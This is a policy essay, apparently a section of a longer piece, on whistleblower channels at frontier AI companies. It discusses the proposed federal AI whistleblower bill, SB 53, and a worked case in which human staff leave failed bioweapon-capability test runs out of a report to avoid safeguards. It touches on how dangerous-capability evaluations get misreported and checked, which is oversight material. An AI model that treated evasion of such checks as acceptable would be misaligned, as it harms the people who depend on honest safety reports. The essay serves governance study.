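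An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and damages that include her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

The words about danger matter most because California's general whistleblower law protects only people who report a breach of a law or regulation. The Institute for Law & AI points out this limit and gives the example of a company that releases a model after its own tests show that, with a little manipulation, the model gives extremely effective help with making biological weapons. An employee who warned the government might have no breach to report. California's SB 53 now fills part of this gap.

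Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want to remove the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that the employee would have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and that the company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. An intermediary might even help the company, which could present a meeting with its ombuds as the appropriate response. The bill also leaves out breaches of state AI laws and the staff of outside evaluators, who usually have no contract of their own with the developer. Koch co-wrote both this analysis and the guide, so much of the published criticism comes from one campaign, though its point about the wording is easy to check against the bill's text.

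The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general and Congress, but it does not create an ombuds, hotline or other office. Within the company, it covers reports to a supervisor or to a colleague whom the employee reasonably believes can investigate the misconduct or "take any other action to address" it. A guardian with access to the board would probably qualify. A neutral ombuds might not, because the role deliberately carries no authority to act on complaints. The outside members of a joint council would not, because they do not work for the employee's company. If Congress passes the bill as it stands, a company that sets up a neutral ombuds or a joint council should promise in writing not to retaliate against people who use it.

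In June 2026 Grassley and a Democratic colleague, Chris Coons, offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). Grassley then tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). Lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, meets in January, and if neither bill has passed by then, the sponsors will have to start again.

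### What is different about AI companies

Unlike a nuclear inspector, who can compare a pump test with a written standard, an AI researcher who thinks a model is dangerous often has no standard to cite. Few people outside the company could tell whether she is right, so an intermediary without technical help would have to choose between her opinion and her manager's.

Companies also have good reasons for secrecy. A rival could profit from a model's design, and the results of a weapons test could help someone build the weapon. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects employees who disclose a trade secret only if they do so in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, and only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. An outside ombuds is normally neither an official nor a lawyer, so employees need their company's written permission to share secrets with one.

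Equity gives a company unusual leverage over its staff. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned when he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Engineers at Anthropic report median pay of about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity, according to Gitau and colleagues. Employees may not yet be able to sell that equity, which is worth roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year. Courts have not settled whether "back pay" includes shares that an employee would have earned later, so the bill's double back pay may be worth much less than it sounds.

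Many staff are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, so losing a job can mean leaving the country. A court order reinstating such an employee two years later may come too late to help.

Finally, safety researchers are employed to look for problems. Ganz and Koch warn that an employer may argue that a researcher who reported a danger was "merely doing their job" and so does not count as a whistleblower. A hospital nurse who reports understaffing is less likely to face that argument.

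### Five people and six missing runs

Suppose a researcher at a frontier AI company tests whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Her team runs the test 40 times, and the model gives dangerous help in eight runs, or 20%. But the report to the company's leaders covers only 34 runs and two of these failures, or about 6%. The company's rules call for stronger safeguards when the failure rate is above 10%, and the company plans to release the model in three weeks.

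The manager who wrote the report says a software bug spoiled the six missing runs. He could be right. If the bug showed the model part of the answer key, for example, he was right to throw those runs out. The researcher doubts this explanation, and someone would have to read the logs to settle it. Only the manager, the researcher and three colleagues know about the missing runs, so if anyone asks about them, the manager will have four people to suspect.

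| Design | Who learns her name | First useful step | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house neutral ombuds | The ombuds | Within days | Nothing |
| Guardian reporting to the board | The guardian, and a director if she agrees | Within days | Nothing alone, but the board can demand the logs |
| Jointly governed outside council | The group handling her case, including a company member | Within weeks | Whatever the company agreed to in the council's charter |
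| Statutory office | Officials with a legal duty of secrecy | A reply within a week, an answer within three months | Logs and testimony, if the law provides for it |

The times are estimates, except that the statutory office's are the EU's legal limits, which Ganz and Koch cite as a model.

A neutral ombuds could see her the same day. The ombuds could not read the logs or decide whether the bug was real but, with her permission, could suggest to the head of research that every report on dangerous capabilities list the excluded runs and the reason for each. The suggestion would apply to every team, so it would not point to hers. If the head of research adopted it at once, the manager would have to justify excluding the six runs in writing before the release. If he adopted it only for future reports, the company would release this model on the 6% figure, and her visit would not count as notice.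 The ombuds probably could not use the exception for imminent harm, and a judge might later order the ombuds to testify.

A guardian would press for an answer, and telling the guardian would count as telling the company. The guardian should be able to go straight to an independent director, bypassing a chief executive who wants the release to go ahead. The director could have the logs within days. Requesting only this team's logs would expose the researcher, so the director could ask for the logs behind the last ten capability reports. If five people know the details of each report, the tip could have come from any of about 50.

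Understanding the logs is harder. Most directors could not read them, and the manager is one of the people best placed to explain them. The board would therefore need its own outside expert, already under contract and cleared to see the material. The board may also have approved the release date, and its members may own shares. If the directors decide to accept the 6% figure, the guardian has to take the case outside the company while still working for them.

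An outside council could follow the model of the Hanford Concerns Council, where company representatives, employee advocates and neutral members settled disputes together. Some of the neutral members would need experience running dangerous-capability tests. A small group from the council would read the logs and question the team, and the company would promise in advance to carry out anything the whole council agreed on. A researcher who raised a concern would get a technical judgement from people who do not work for the company, and the council could negotiate a move to another team if her manager retaliated against her.

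But the council would act only by unanimous agreement, so the company's representatives could block a finding. Three weeks is also very little time to collect documents, interview people and get ten members to agree. The company could promise to hold a release while a case is open, though it would probably refuse to let a single complaint stop a major product. It could more easily promise to mark the report as disputed, so that whoever approves the release knows the figure is contested.

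A statutory office could order the company to preserve the logs and hand them over. With powers like those of Slovakia's whistleblower office, it could also block the researcher's dismissal. In California, she would probably have a legal basis for going to it, since leaving out valid runs might breach the safety framework that SB 53 requires the company to follow. But an answer within three months would come long after the release, so the office would need an urgent procedure. It would also need staff who can tell a real bug from an excuse, and would compete for them with companies that pay half a million dollars a year. A legislature would have to create the office, and politicians can later try to dismantle it, as Slovakia's government and the US Department of Homeland Security have done with similar offices.

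If one of the five worked for an outside evaluator, the federal bill would not protect that person from the developer. Gitau and colleagues say such people might notice, for example, selective reporting of evaluation results.

All four designs rely on one of five people coming forward. A company could reduce that reliance by automatically recording every run in a log that the team cannot edit, and letting an embedded assessor or the board's expert compare the log with the report. Either one would then find the six runs even if nobody came forward. An intermediary would still have to handle concerns that a log would not record, such as pressure from a manager to design an easier test.

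### A signed dissent as a complement

The dispute over the six runs is partly technical, so the researcher could also use a procedure like the US nuclear regulator's process for differing professional opinions. Unlike at the regulator, the official who answers her should come from outside the office that wrote the report, and everyone who decides on the release should see her signed statement.

An employee who files a dissent would give up her anonymity, but if only four people could have raised the concern, she may have little anonymity to lose. She would gain a dated record that she had warned the company. That record might be her best evidence if the company dismissed her, as long as the procedure states that filing a dissent counts as a protected report and not just as part of her job.

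The dissent could affect this release only if it were handled in time. The nuclear regulator's new target of up to 21 business days could be too slow, since a release three weeks away leaves only 15. The company could set a limit of ten business days for disputes about a model nearing release, and require the board to see any dissent still open on release day.

Many of the nuclear regulator's dissenters reported poor appraisals, and a researcher who expects the same will not sign a safety concern. The neutral ombuds can help her decide whether to file one and how to word it. The guardian can later check her next appraisal and grant of shares.

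### Objections and replies

Companies worry most about leaks. The Institute for Law & AI agrees that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring one of its employees. Such a law could also protect people who publish dangerous details. But an intermediary needs far less than the full secret. The researcher can explain that a report covers 34 of 40 runs without describing the model's design or the dangerous answers, and an expert can read the logs on the company's premises. An in-house ombuds or guardian need not take anything outside the company. The risk is greater for a council or a government office, which would hold sensitive material from several companies and attract spies.

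Staffing costs are a weak objection to an independent ombudsperson. The whistleblower ombuds office in the US House of Representatives costs 0.25% of the annual revenue above which SB 53's duties for large developers apply, and a start-up with 40 employees could share an ombuds office with other companies. Delay is a more serious concern, because postponing a major model's release by a week could cost more than the office's budget for a decade. That is a reason to let the board decide whether to delay a release and give the ombudsperson only the right to raise the question with the board.

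Critics can also point out that AI employees already have hotlines, SB 53's anonymous channel, the European AI Office's tool, outside assessors and the AI Whistleblower Initiative. But most of these channels take reports, and an employee who is unsure whether she has anything to report needs advice first. Third Opinion and a free lawyer can give her some of that advice, which weakens the case for a neutral ombuds. However, neither can go to the head of research on her behalf, as a guardian or an ombuds could.

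The worry that an internal office would keep people away from regulators is harder to answer, since companies prefer complaints that stay inside. *Call on AI Companies*, a post urging companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays awards to people who report securities fraud. Three quarters of award recipients had first tried to raise the problem inside their organisation. This suggests that most people raise concerns internally first whether or not an ombuds exists. But the figure includes only people who eventually went to the regulator, so it leaves out anyone whom an internal channel persuaded to stop.

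The federal bill borrows its complaint procedure from an aviation whistleblower law, which gives an employee 90 days after the retaliation to complain to the Department of Labor. An employee who spent four months talking with an ombuds after a demotion could miss that deadline. An ombuds should tell every visitor at the first meeting which outside bodies they can go to and the deadline for each. An office that tracked how often it did this would have a good answer to the critics.

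The last objection is that a company will control whatever it pays for. The first Hanford council closed when it lost its corporate funding, and an AI company could end an in-house office by cutting its budget. If the company paid several years' costs into a separate fund in advance, it could not suddenly cut off the money. If several developers contributed to a fund for a shared council, no single developer could close it, though they could still agree to let the fund run out. A compulsory levy would prevent that, but it would require legislation.

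AI companies should also pay the ombuds or guardian entirely in cash, a rule that hospitals do not need. An ombuds with $300,000 a year in company shares would lose money if a safety concern delayed a release, so the researcher with the six missing runs would have good reason to talk to someone else.
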